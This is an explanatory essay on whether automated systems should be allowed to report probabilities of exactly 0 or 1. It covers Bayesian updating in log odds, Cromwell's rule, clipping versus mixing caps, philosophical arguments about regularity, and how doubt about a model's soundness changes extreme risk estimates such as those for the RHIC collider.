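# Should automated systems be forbidden to report confidence of exactly 0 or 1?

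## What zero and one do to a calculation, and what a cap changes

An automated system's confidence is the probability it reports that a statement or answer is correct. A program that reads chest scans may give 0.97 for the presence of a tumour, a weather model 0.2 for rain tomorrow, and a language model 0.9 for the correctness of its own answer. The scale runs from 0, for a statement that is certainly false, to 1, for one that is certainly true. Designers disagree about whether a system should ever report either extreme. Some forbid exactly 0 and 1, while others keep every report within a fixed range such as 0.001 to 0.999. Builders of forecasting programs often set such a range. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of tournament analyses, setting a maximum and minimum on predictions was the practice that most separated the better winners from the rest in autumn 2025.

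The argument for a limit starts from the fact that once a calculation sets a probability to 0 or 1, no later evidence can change it. The argument against is that some systems have excellent grounds for reporting 0.99999, and a rule that makes them report 0.99 hides how strong those grounds are. Judging either argument requires knowing what the number means and how evidence changes it.

In *The Philosophy of Statistics*, Dennis Lindley (2000) measures uncertainty by comparing it with a random draw from an urn. If a person finds an event as uncertain as drawing a red ball from an urn in which 97 of the 100 balls are red, that person's probability for the event is 0.97. The probability depends on the person's information, so someone with different information may reasonably hold a different one. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of statements that prove true,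 connects these probabilities to the world. If a system is calibrated, nine in ten of the statements it reports at 0.9 are correct, and so are all of the statements it reports at 1.

### Odds, log odds and the effect of evidence

Evidence is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of a statement with probability p are p/(1 − p), so 0.5 becomes 1 (or 1:1), 0.9 becomes 9:1, and 0.2 becomes 1:4. Alan Turing, in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a codebreaking paper from the Second World War that appeared in a typeset edition in 2015, stated the rule for updating them. He called it the factor principle; it is Bayes' rule in odds form:

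posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the statement is true, divided by its probability if the statement is false.

Turing's illustration uses figures that he admits are wrong. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1:4. Two thirds of those men die in bed, compared with a quarter of men who die of something else. A death in bed therefore has a likelihood ratio of 8/3, which raises the odds of heart failure from 1:4 to 2:3, a probability of 0.4. Suppose the dead man's father also died of heart failure (likelihood ratio 2.4) and his bedroom was on the ground floor (likelihood ratio 10). If the three facts are independent both among men who die of heart failure and among men who do not, the ratios multiply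 to 64 and the odds become 16:1.

Because long chains of multiplication are awkward to compute, Turing worked with logarithms, which turn the products into sums. The log odds of p are ln(p/(1 − p)). In the example, the prior of −1.39 plus evidence of 4.16 gives 2.77. An even chance has log odds of 0, and the scale has no upper or lower limit.

The log scale also shows that a small change in probability can require much more evidence than a larger one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, on the site Read the Sequences, compares two changes in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Moving from 0.502 to 0.503 takes about 0.02 decibels of evidence. Moving from 0.9999 to 0.99999 takes 10 decibels, though the change in probability is only about a tenth as large. Each further nine takes another 10 decibels, and a probability of 1 lies at plus infinity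 and 0 at minus infinity.

Under Bayes' rule, a prior of 0 stays at 0 however good the evidence is, because zero odds multiplied by any finite likelihood ratio are still zero. A prior of 1 likewise stays at 1, because its odds are infinite and dividing them by any finite number leaves them infinite.

Unlike a prior of zero, a prior of one in a million can rise with evidence. The blogger John D. Cook calls this the difference between a sceptical mind and a closed one. A prior of one in a million has odds of 1:999,999. If independent pieces of evidence arrive, each ten times more probable if the statement is true than if it is false, the probability rises to about one in a thousand after three pieces and about one in eleven after five. After six, the odds are almost exactly 1:1, and three more such pieces would take the probability to 0.999. Turing gives an example from codebreaking. He put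 the chance that a new cipher always had the letters V and G in two particular places at one in five million. Three messages with V and G in those places, each a coincidence of one in 676 if no such rule existed, brought the odds to about 60:1 in favour.

Leaving a possibility out of a calculation also gives it a prior of 0, which can be easy to miss. *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995), a draft chapter of the physicist E. T. Jaynes's textbook on probability, gives the example of a box of widgets that came either from a machine that makes one in six defective or from one that makes one in three defective. An inspector tests fifty widgets and finds them all defective. If those two machines are the only hypotheses, Bayes' rule gives a probability within about one part in 10¹⁴ of 1 that the box came from the one-in-three machine, although that machine would almost never produce fifty defective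 widgets in a row. Jaynes then adds a third machine, which makes 99 in 100 defective, and gives it a prior of one in a million. Eleven defective widgets in a row are then enough to make it the most probable source.

Evidence of finite strength cannot move a probability from between 0 and 1 to either endpoint, as Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out. A system reaches an endpoint only if someone set the prior to 0 or 1, a computer rounded away a very small number, or the update used an infinite likelihood ratio. An infinite ratio appears whenever a model treats an observation as impossible under one hypothesis. If a designer enters "this alarm never sounds in a healthy engine", a single alarm sends the probability of a fault to 1. If a second instrument then gives a reading that the designer entered as impossible in a faulty engine, the update multiplies infinity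 by zero, which is undefined.

### Cromwell's rule

Lindley named the advice against zeros Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell. In 1650 Cromwell, camped outside Edinburgh with his army, wrote to the Church of Scotland to dissuade it from supporting Charles II. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* gives a short form of his plea, "think it possible you may be mistaken". In a passage from *Making Decisions* that Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule* reproduces, Lindley recommends keeping a little probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese. Without it, an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese "will leave you unmoved".

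The formal version adds a condition to the rules of probability, which by themselves permit a zero anywhere. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* (1980), Lindley proposed that when a quantity can take only finitely many values, none of them should have probability zero. In his 2000 paper, the condition is that the probability of A given B equals 1 only if A is a logical consequence of B.

That last clause exempts logic. Most people would give a probability of 0.1 that the millionth digit of π is a 7. Lindley accepts that the probability may go to 0 or 1 once a long and accurate calculation has settled the digit. Others would extend the rule to logical facts, arguing that calculations also go wrong. This disagreement is part of a wider dispute over whether a rational believer may ever be certain.

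Cromwell's rule sets no minimum probability. Lindley's one in a million is an illustration, and one in a billion would also satisfy the rule. The rule applies to what a person believes before seeing the evidence, not to what they tell others afterwards. An engineer who cites it to justify a program that never displays more than 99% is therefore making a very different argument from Lindley's.

### Four limits that go under one name

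A ban on 0 and 1 excludes only those two values. A cap keeps confidence between a lower limit ε, called the floor, and 1 − ε. Either rule can apply to the numbers a system reports or to the numbers it uses in its internal calculations. People who argue about "never being 100% sure" can mean any of these, and an argument for one often fails for another.

Two scales written for human intelligence analysts show the difference between a ban and a cap. The British scale, in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), attaches verbal terms to ranges of probability, from "remote chance", which starts just above 0%, to "almost certain", which stops just below 100%, so it bans only 0% and 100% themselves. The American scale, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), runs from 1% to 99%, which is a cap with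 ε = 0.01. An American analyst who thinks an event 99.9% likely has no term that strictly fits. Both documents govern what analysts write, not what they privately think.

The ban alone does very little, because it still permits a confidence of 1 − 10⁻³⁰⁰. Six pieces of opposing evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would raise a one-in-a-million doubt to an even chance, but they would only lower this confidence to 1 − 10⁻²⁹⁴. Reaching even odds would take three hundred. A system that acted on such a number would stake everything its owner has to win a penny, just as it would at exactly 1. In double-precision arithmetic, a computer cannot even store 1 − 10⁻³⁰⁰ separately from 1, because the nearest value below 1 that it can hold is about 1 − 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. The ban does prevent undefined operations such as the logarithm of zero, and programmers use it for that purpose. The documentation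 for *sklearn.metrics.log_loss*, a scoring function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, describes a limit at the machine's precision, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for double-precision numbers. That is formally a cap, but it is so close to 0 and 1 that it prevents arithmetic errors and does almost nothing to reduce overconfidence.

Whether a cap applies to a system's internal probability or only to its reports matters at least as much as where the cap is set. Suppose two systems cannot report above 0.99. One has an internal probability of 0.999 and the other has 1, so both report 0.99. Two pieces of opposing evidence then arrive, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. The first system's internal odds fall from 999:1 to about 10:1, and its report drops to 0.91. The second system still reports 0.99 and always will. Capping its reports hides its certainty from readers but does not allow evidence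 to change its belief.

A probability can freeze even when every report is moderate. Lindley describes a scientist who is sure that a sequence of zeros and ones behaves like the tosses of a fair coin. After a hundred zeros in a row, the scientist's probability for a one on the next trial is still 0.5. A cap on reports would not change this, because the zero is in the model, which gives no probability to any bias other than one half. If the scientist allows for an unknown bias, the run of zeros lowers the probability of a one, but the prediction for a strictly alternating sequence stays near 0.5, because half of its entries are ones. A model in which each entry may depend on the previous entry handles the alternation but misses patterns of three. Lindley advises working with a simple model that has a probability near one, and being ready to abandon it when the data look strange.

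Limiting the internal numbers instead can make the result depend on the order in which evidence arrives. Suppose a system starts at even odds and keeps its working probability between 0.01 and 0.99 after every update. It receives six supporting pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, and then two opposing pieces of the same strength. The second supporting piece takes the system to its limit of 99:1, the next four have no effect, and the two opposing pieces bring it back to just under 0.5. If the opposing pieces come first, it finishes at 0.99. Bayes' rule without the limit gives 10,000:1 in either order. The capped system does recover quickly if the early evidence turns out to be bad, and someone who expects bad evidence may want that. But the limit is a crude way to achieve this, because it discards sound evidence just as readily.

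### Clipping and mixing

There are two common ways to enforce a cap. Clipping replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit and leaves the rest alone. Mixing pulls every value towards a fallback probability q, by the formula

r = (1 − λ)p + λq

where p is the original confidence, r the reported one, and λ the weight on the fallback. With λ = 0.02 and q = 0.5 the formula becomes r = 0.98p + 0.01, so a confidence of 0 turns into 0.01 and a confidence of 1 into 0.99. The range is the same as for clipping with ε = 0.01.

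| Original confidence | After clipping | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.892 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.98902 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Clipping makes 0.999 and 1 identical, so nobody who sees only the report can tell which it was. Mixing keeps them in order, and a receiver who knows λ and q can reverse the formula to recover the original number if the report gives enough decimals. At two decimals, both values read 0.99 and can't be told apart. But mixing also alters numbers that were never near the limits. For example, it changes 0.9 to 0.892, which is slightly too low if 0.9 was well calibrated.

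The fallback also need not be one half. For a disease that affects one person in a thousand, q = 0.001 is a more natural choice, and with the same λ the reports then range from 0.00002 to about 0.98. The lower limit is now almost zero and the upper limit has dropped, which may surprise a designer who wanted a symmetrical range.

Clipping and mixing each have a theorem behind them, and both theorems use log loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), a paper on estimates from language models that act as judges, proves that a forecaster confined to a range gets the best expected score by clipping the true probability to the nearest allowed value. *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors* (2023) proves that the mixing formula adds at most 2λ to the log loss, whatever happens,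 for any λ up to one half. At λ = 0.02 the extra penalty is never above 0.04, whereas an unmixed report of 1 that proves false has an infinite penalty.

The choice between clipping and mixing depends on what the designer distrusts. If the system's numbers are sound and the range is only a requirement of the task, clipping is right, because there is no reason to change a 0.9. Mixing makes sense if the designer thinks there is a chance λ that the whole calculation is worthless and that q would be the better answer, because that doubt applies to 0.9 as much as to 0.999.

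## Whether a rational believer may ever be certain

Lindley's advice about the moon and the green cheese has a more general form in philosophy, called regularity. This is the thesis that every proposition that could be true should have a probability above 0, so only a proposition that cannot be false should have a probability of 1. Alan Hájek's lecture slides *Staying Regular?* list Harold Jeffreys, Rudolf Carnap, Leonard Savage and David Lewis among those who have suggested or defended it. Like Cromwell's rule, regularity concerns credences, or degrees of belief. If rationality requires regularity, then any machine that reasons with probabilities should keep exact certainty out of its internal ones, however good its evidence.

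### A bet that can lose and cannot win

The best-known argument for regularity extends an older argument about betting. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for a claim as the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true. Someone whose probability is 0.7 would price the bet at 70p. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the person's own prices, that together guarantee them a loss. De Finetti proved that prices are safe from Dutch books exactly when they obey the axioms of probability.

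Safety from a guaranteed loss is a weak standard, as Flaminio (2021) explains in *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events*. A bookmaker who sells a bet on a possible event for nothing can never win and may have to pay out, yet the price of 0 breaks no axiom. Abner Shimony and John Kemeny objected to this in 1955. With a credence of 1, their argument runs as follows:

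1. Someone has credence 1 that a bridge will be open tomorrow, although it might close.
2. The fair price of a ticket that pays £1 if the bridge is open is therefore £1.
3. If the bridge is open, the buyer gets the £1 back and has gained nothing. If it is closed, the buyer has lost £1.
4. Refusing the ticket costs nothing either way, so refusing is never worse than buying and is sometimes better.

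Shimony and Kemeny concluded that no rational person would call a bet fair if it could lose money but never make any, and so that no rational person has credence 1 in a claim that might be false. They proposed a standard, now called strict coherence, under which any set of bets with a possible loss must also have a possible gain. Kemeny's *Fair bets and inductive probabilities* (1955) proves that regularity, an axiom he describes as "highly controversial", is exactly the further axiom this stricter standard needs.

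A person can violate regularity without holding any credence of 0 or 1. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, describes someone who is as confident that tomorrow will be rainy and hot as that it will be rainy. Suppose both credences are 0.5. This person will sell for £5 a bet that pays £10 if it rains, and buy for £5 a bet that pays £10 if it rains and is hot. The bets cancel out if the day is dry or if it is wet and hot, but the person loses £10 if it is wet and cold, and cannot gain in any weather. The two equal credences imply a probability of 0 for cold rain, even though the person never stated it. Checking a machine's reports for 0s and 1s would therefore miss this kind of violation.

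The buyer of the bridge ticket faces only a possible loss, and critics of the argument doubt that this is as bad as a certain one. Kenny Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, disputes a different step, the assumption that a person must regard a bet at exactly the fair price as acceptable. He assumes only that people accept bets at prices better than fair. De Finetti's argument still works under this weaker assumption, because a Dutch book guarantees a loss of some definite size, so a bookmaker can improve every price slightly and still leave the bettor with a loss. Shimony and Kemeny's argument fails, because someone who buys the bridge ticket at 99.9p can win a tenth of a penny.

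Someone with credence 1 in a claim would bet on it even at very high stakes. Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that such a person should accept a penny in return for being tortured if the claim is false. Easwaran replies that this argument would also rule out some credences below 1, since someone whose credence was close enough to 1 should accept the same bargain. The reply is fair, and it counts equally against a ban on only 0 and 1, which would still permit those credences.

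### Doubt about arithmetic

Regularity, as Shimony and Kemeny understood it, allows certainty about logic and mathematics because a theorem cannot be false. Yudkowsky makes no such exception. His essay on log odds, *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (Read the Sequences), proposes to exclude both numbers from the probabilities, as mathematicians exclude plus and minus infinity from the real numbers. A companion essay, *Infinite Certainty* (Read the Sequences), extends this doubt to arithmetic.

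Yudkowsky guesses that 2 + 2 = 4 is always and exactly true, but he doubts that a believer can be certain of it, because their evidence came through a memory and a brain that can both go wrong. He uses calibration to quantify this doubt. Someone who is 99.99% confident of a statement is in effect claiming that they could make 10,000 independent statements with the same confidence and get about one wrong. He thinks 2 + 2 = 4 might reach that level but doubts that "53 is a prime number" would, because a person who made 10,000 claims of that kind, each checked by a new method, would get more than one wrong.

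Higher confidence soon becomes absurd on this test. At 99.9999%, the speaker must make a million statements with about one error, which would take roughly a year at one statement every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day. At 99.9999999999%, the speaker must make a trillion statements. Yudkowsky puts that at a hundred human lifetimes, but at the same rate of speech it would take about 950,000 years.

The test is a good way to correct carelessly high confidence, such as 99.99%. It does not quite show that a confidence of 1 is forbidden, because a speaker who used 1 only for statements that were all true would be perfectly calibrated. Its result also depends on which statements count as equally secure, since an adult who errs once in 10,000 claims about primes may never err about 2 + 2.

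Much of the disagreement over arithmetic comes from confusing two statements. Suppose a program tests whether 53 is prime by dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and finds a remainder each time. The statement "53 is prime" could not have been false, and standard probability theory gives it probability 1. The theory does not fix the probability of "This program's answer is correct", which could have been false because the code might contain a bug or a bit in memory might flip. A machine that reports confidence in its own answers is reporting on the second statement, where Yudkowsky's doubt is sound even if he is wrong about mathematics.

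His larger proposal, to do without 0 and 1 entirely, conflicts with the axioms of probability, which assign probability 1 to the set of all possibilities under consideration. If rain has probability 0.7 and no rain has 0.3, then "rain or no rain" has probability 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. Anyone who rejects that 1 must give up the addition rule or one of the two probabilities.

Yudkowsky acknowledges this, pointing out that a rolled die is not certain to show a number from 1 to 6, since it might land on its edge or be hit by a meteor. One can add a seventh outcome, "anything else", but the seven outcomes together then have probability 1, so it is still certain that one of them will happen. He calls such a catch-all a magical symbol and says he would prefer a theory that managed without it, but his essay does not supply one. Until somebody does, a program that caps "rain or no rain" at 0.99 and leaves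 the parts at 0.7 and 0.3 is using inconsistent probabilities.

### More outcomes than probabilities

Even with logic exempted, regularity cannot hold when there are too many possible outcomes to list. At most ten mutually exclusive outcomes can each have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can each have 1/100 or more, and so on. Every outcome with a positive probability appears at some stage, so a single numbered list could include them all. The points on a line are uncountable, meaning that no such list can include them all, so nearly all of them must have probability 0.

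The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who doesn't know a coin's bias and spreads belief evenly over every value from 0 to 1, so that the probability of the bias lying in any interval equals the interval's length. "The coin is exactly fair" corresponds to an interval of length zero, so it gets probability 0. Yet the coin may be fair, and nothing in this person's beliefs seems unreasonable. Easwaran adds an example from physics, the exact value of a constant of nature that measurement has narrowed to a range but not to a point.

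David Lewis and Brian Skyrms answered that such propositions have infinitesimal probabilities, greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. In the 1960s the mathematician Abraham Robinson had constructed the hyperreals, a number system that contains infinitesimals and obeys the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Williamson's objection, published in 2007, uses only those rules and an example with two coins.

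Two people will each toss a fair coin once a second forever, the first starting at second 1 and the other at second 2. Let x be the probability that the first person's coin always lands heads.

- The second coin's tosses are the same kind of endless sequence, begun a second later, so the probability that it always lands heads is also x.
- From second 2 onwards the two coins are tossed at the same moments. The probability that the first coin lands heads on every toss after its first is therefore x as well.
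- For the first coin to land heads every time, it must land heads on its first toss, with probability 1/2, and then on all the rest, with probability x. So x = x/2.

Only 0 satisfies that equation, in both the real numbers and the hyperreals. Although an endless run of heads is possible, it therefore has no positive probability, not even an infinitesimal one.

A defender of infinitesimals has to reject one of the first two steps. Ruth Weintraub rejects the first and gives the later sequence the higher probability, though it is hard to see why the starting time should matter. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* finds the same defect in much simpler, bounded sets of outcomes, where regularity implies that moving a set rigidly can change its probability. The paper concludes that laws of physics that are the same everywhere and at all times could not determine such probabilities.

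Infinitesimals can give a positive probability to each point a dart might hit on a line of real numbers, but Hájek describes an arms race in which the critic enlarges the set of outcomes and the defender enlarges the stock of numbers. Alexander Pruss proved in *cardinality and bayesian regularity* (2012) that the critic can always win, because regularity fails when there are more outcomes than available probability values.

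### Two cases against the norm

Hájek thinks reason does not require regularity, the thesis that a rational person gives some credence to every possible proposition. Part of his case depends on what "possible" means. If it means logically possible, a rational person must give some credence to "Clinton is the number 17", which no rule of logic excludes. If it covers every way the world could have been, people must give some credence to the absence of all thinking beings, which each of them can see to be false. Tang shows in *Regularity Reformulated* that if "possible" means compatible with what the person believes, the thesis no longer restrains overconfidence as intended, because anyone who believes that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE may be certain of it.

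Hájek accepts that giving up regularity has a drawback. Suppose a person may choose between nothing and a ticket that pays a million dollars if a dart lands exactly on the midpoint of a line. The midpoint has probability 0, so the ticket's expected value is 0 and standard decision theory ranks the two options equally. Hájek would take the ticket because it can only help, and he concludes that the standard theory needs repair. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* he also uses decision theory to argue against regularity, on the grounds that it conflicts with the Bayesian account of rational action.

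Easwaran replies to the argument from stubbornness, that a prior of 0 can never rise. This is true if P(A | B), the probability of A given B, is defined as P(A and B) divided by P(B), which has no value when P(B) is 0. Karl Popper and others instead took conditional probability as basic. On their approach, someone who gave probability 0 to each of two exact landing points for a dart can learn that it hit one of them and move to 1/2 for each. Evidence that itself had probability 0 can therefore raise a probability of 0. Similarly, only evidence of infinitesimal probability can raise an infinitesimal probability to an ordinary value.

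Easwaran thinks the deeper mistake is to expect a single number to describe everything about a belief. A believer also has a set of live possibilities, and the midpoint of the line can belong to that set even though its probability is 0. An outcome can therefore have probability 0 without being ruled out. Many computer programs store only the probability. A classifier that gives a label 0 usually has no separate record that the label is still possible, so Easwaran's defence of harmless zeros does not cover it.

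### Learning from evidence that may be wrong

Learning even a single fact about the world also breaks regularity under conditioning, the standard Bayesian rule. A person who learns E replaces the probability of each claim A with P(A | E). Since P(E | E) = 1, the probability of E becomes 1 and the probability of its denial becomes 0, even when E could be false.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised a rule for evidence that falls short of certainty. Experience moves the probability of E to some new value q, which need not be 1, and every other claim follows by the formula

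new P(A) = P(A | E) × q + P(A | not E) × (1 − q)

The rule assumes that the experience changes how probable E is but not how strongly E bears on A.

Suppose a program monitoring a storage tank assigns probability 0.2 to the inlet valve being open. The tank will overflow with probability 0.6 if the valve is open and 0.1 if it is not, so the probability of an overflow is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.2. A camera then returns a dim image in which the valve looks open, and the program raises its probability that the valve is open to 0.8. By Jeffrey's rule, the probability of an overflow becomes 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5. If a sharper image later lowers the probability of an open valve to 0.05, the probability of an overflow falls to 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.125.

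If a program had conditioned on "the valve is open" after the dim image, it would have assigned a probability of 0.6 to the overflow and 1 to the valve being open. The sharper image could not then have changed the probability that the valve was open.

Engineers can often get the same answer with ordinary conditioning if they choose the evidence more carefully. Here, the evidence is that the camera returned the reading "open". If the camera gives that reading for 80% of open valves and 5% of the others, the likelihood ratio is 16, the odds on an open valve rise from 1:4 to 4:1, and the probability is again 0.8. The risk of overflow is still 0.5, provided the reading is relevant to overflow only through what it indicates about the valve. The program now assigns probability 1 to an entry in its own log, but only 0.8 to the valve being open. The log entry could also be wrong, since files get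 corrupted, and Jeffrey's rule would handle that uncertainty too.

### A machine with finitely many outcomes

The infinite cases have little bearing on the tank monitor or on an image classifier with a thousand labels, because a thousand positive numbers can add up to 1 without infinitesimals. Flaminio reports that, for finitely many events that are simply true or false, a set of prices is strictly coherent exactly when it fits a probability function that gives 0 only to contradictions. Popper's way of escaping a zero doesn't help such a machine. A digital sensor has a limited number of readings, and a sensible model gives each a positive probability, so a label that starts at 0 will stay there.

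For machines like these, there is a good case for regularity in the internal numbers, meaning that every state of the world the machine cannot exclude by logic should have a positive probability. The best critics of regularity have mostly been arguing about something else. The machine should still give probability 1 to "the valve is open or not open", but not to "the valve is open or closed", because valves can jam halfway.

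Like Cromwell's rule, strict coherence sets no minimum for these probabilities. If the person with the bridge ticket admits a doubt of ε, the fair price drops to £(1 − ε), and the ticket can now yield a gain of £ε. With ε at 10⁻¹², the possible gain is only a trillionth of a pound, but any gain above zero is enough for strict coherence.

The tank monitor can reach such figures quickly. If the camera returns "open" ten times and the program treats the readings as independent, its doubt about the valve falls to about four in a trillion. That probability is regular even if a single smear on the lens produced all ten readings.

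## When the model behind the number may be wrong

The tank monitor's reported chance of error, four in a trillion, is an in-model probability, meaning that it holds only if the model is sound. The calculation does not include the chance that a lens is so dirty that the camera returns "open" whatever the valve is doing. If one camera in a thousand has such a lens, the omitted chance is more than 200 million times the reported one.

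### The chance that an argument is unsound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much a doubt of this kind should change a number. They were writing about experts who estimate the risk of a global catastrophe, but the mathematics is the same for a camera. Let X be the catastrophe, A the statement that the expert's argument is sound, and ¬A the statement that it is not. One of the last two must be true, so

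P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A)

Since P(X and A) = P(X | A)P(A), and likewise for ¬A, this becomes

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | ¬A)P(¬A)

The expert has supplied only P(X | A). An argument can include a safeguard against a mistake in one of its parts, such as a second route to the same step, but no argument can fully account for the possibility that it fails as a whole.

Suppose an expert calculates that the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at one in a thousand. The reader also thinks a catastrophe unlikely even if there is a flaw, and gives that one in a thousand as well. Then

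P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be a flaw in the argument. If the expert instead calls the catastrophe impossible, P(X | A) is 0, but P(X) is still one in a million.

The correction matters only near the ends of the scale, since the same two doubts would change a risk of 10% to 9.99%. Its size also depends heavily on the probability of disaster given a flaw. If that is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total is two in a billion, which is close to the expert's estimate.

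Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about the calculation behind a one-in-a-billion probability should raise it, because the probability has almost no room to fall and practically any alternative is higher. This is their reply to the objection that a flawed calculation may have overstated the danger as easily as understated it. Near 1, such doubt lowers the probability instead.

*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Scott Alexander, 2010) makes the same point about high probabilities. It separates the confidence internal to a model from the external confidence of someone deciding how far to trust that model. In its example, an election model gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. Programmers write bugs that ruin a calculation, and website staff swap two candidates' figures, far more often than once in a billion times. If such an error has occurred,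 the reader is back to their starting estimate of about 50% (or about 90% for a member of Congress, Alexander adds, because incumbents usually win). So P(X | ¬A), the hardest term to estimate, is roughly the probability a person would have given X without the argument.

On the day of the 2016 American presidential election, Quanta Magazine (2016) reported that Sam Wang of the Princeton Election Consortium gave Hillary Clinton more than a 99% chance of winning, while Nate Silver of FiveThirtyEight gave her a little over 70%. Clinton lost, and although one result cannot establish which model was better calibrated, Silver had given her loss about thirty times the probability that Wang had.

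Alexander's most extreme case is a creationist who calculated odds of 10^4,478,296 to 1 that God made the first living cell. The arithmetic may well have been right, but the creationist left out the possibility that the calculation did not apply. The calculation gave the probability that all the parts of a cell would come together at once by pure chance, which isn't how biologists think life began.

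### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument into the adequacy of its theory (T), the adequacy of the model that applies the theory to the case (M), and the correctness of the calculations (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

The formula treats calculation errors as independent of the other two. "Adequate" here means accurate enough for the purpose, so Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many tasks but not for describing an electron's orbit.

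All three failures have occurred in hard science with high stakes. Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before physicists knew that radioactive decay was heating it. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Faults of this last kind can stay hidden for years. For nine years, a search routine in Java's standard libraries contained a bug that appeared only with very large lists.

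Estimating how often this happens is harder. Cokol and colleagues, cited in Ord's paper, found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in the biomedical database MEDLINE. They estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. To estimate how often people make arithmetic mistakes, Ord and colleagues used data on hospital drug errors, which can be fatal. Across several studies, staff made errors in a median of about 5% of drug administrations, and 15% to 40% of those errors concerned the dose, so about 1–2% of administrations involved a wrong dose. People who assess catastrophic risks probably calculate more reliably, but not by many orders of magnitude, so Ord and colleagues suggest a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in a simple calculation.

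These figures show that careful people make mistakes, but not how often those mistakes overturn a conclusion. If "flaw" means any error, even a misplaced decimal, P(¬A) is large but P(X | ¬A) is small, because most errors don't change the conclusion. If it means only errors that remove all support for the conclusion, P(¬A) is smaller and P(X | ¬A) is larger. Combining P(¬A) from the broad definition with P(X | ¬A) from the narrow one exaggerates the danger.

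### Two colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing strange quarks. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into strange matter, eventually consuming the planet.

Physicists answered that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. But a strangelet from such a collision would probably be moving fast enough to break up, whereas two beams that meet head-on could produce a slow one. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that hit one another in space. Strangelets from those collisions would slow down and end up inside new stars, which they would destroy in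 explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers know roughly how often supernovae occur, so the physicists could calculate that the risk was at most about one in 500 million per year of running the collider.

Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this argument. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the limit.

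Several errors came to light. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that Dar and colleagues misread their own result when they wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Their limit on the risk, one in 500 million a year, would allow a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time. The first version of the laboratory's own review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, described the limit as 100 million times lower than safety required. A limit 100 million times higher would be consistent with probable destruction within five years. The remark was withdrawn after Kent complained. In both cases the physicists misunderstood what their number meant, a kind of error that the division into theory, model and calculation leaves out.

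*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes another loophole that Kent found. If strangelets lasted more than a millionth of a second but less than a million years, those made in a collider could still destroy the Earth, while almost none made in space would survive long enough to leave a visible effect.

Ord and colleagues stress a different flaw, which Tegmark and Bostrom identified in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), when RHIC had already been running for five years. Earth's survival is poor evidence that such catastrophes are rare, because nobody could be living on a planet that had not survived. This flaw matters little for strangelets, since astronomers can see that other planets and very old stars have survived. It is serious for another feared disaster, the decay of the vacuum into a lower-energy state, because the decay would spread at the speed of light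 and give no warning.

Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a correction to the safety argument. If catastrophes were frequent, they argued, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year. Kent replied, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, that the correction itself contained a fundamental error. A strangelet or an asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet exists, so early and late planets have the same chance of surviving any given length of time, and the rate cannot be inferred from the Earth's date of formation. The objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which would also prevent planets from forming afterwards.

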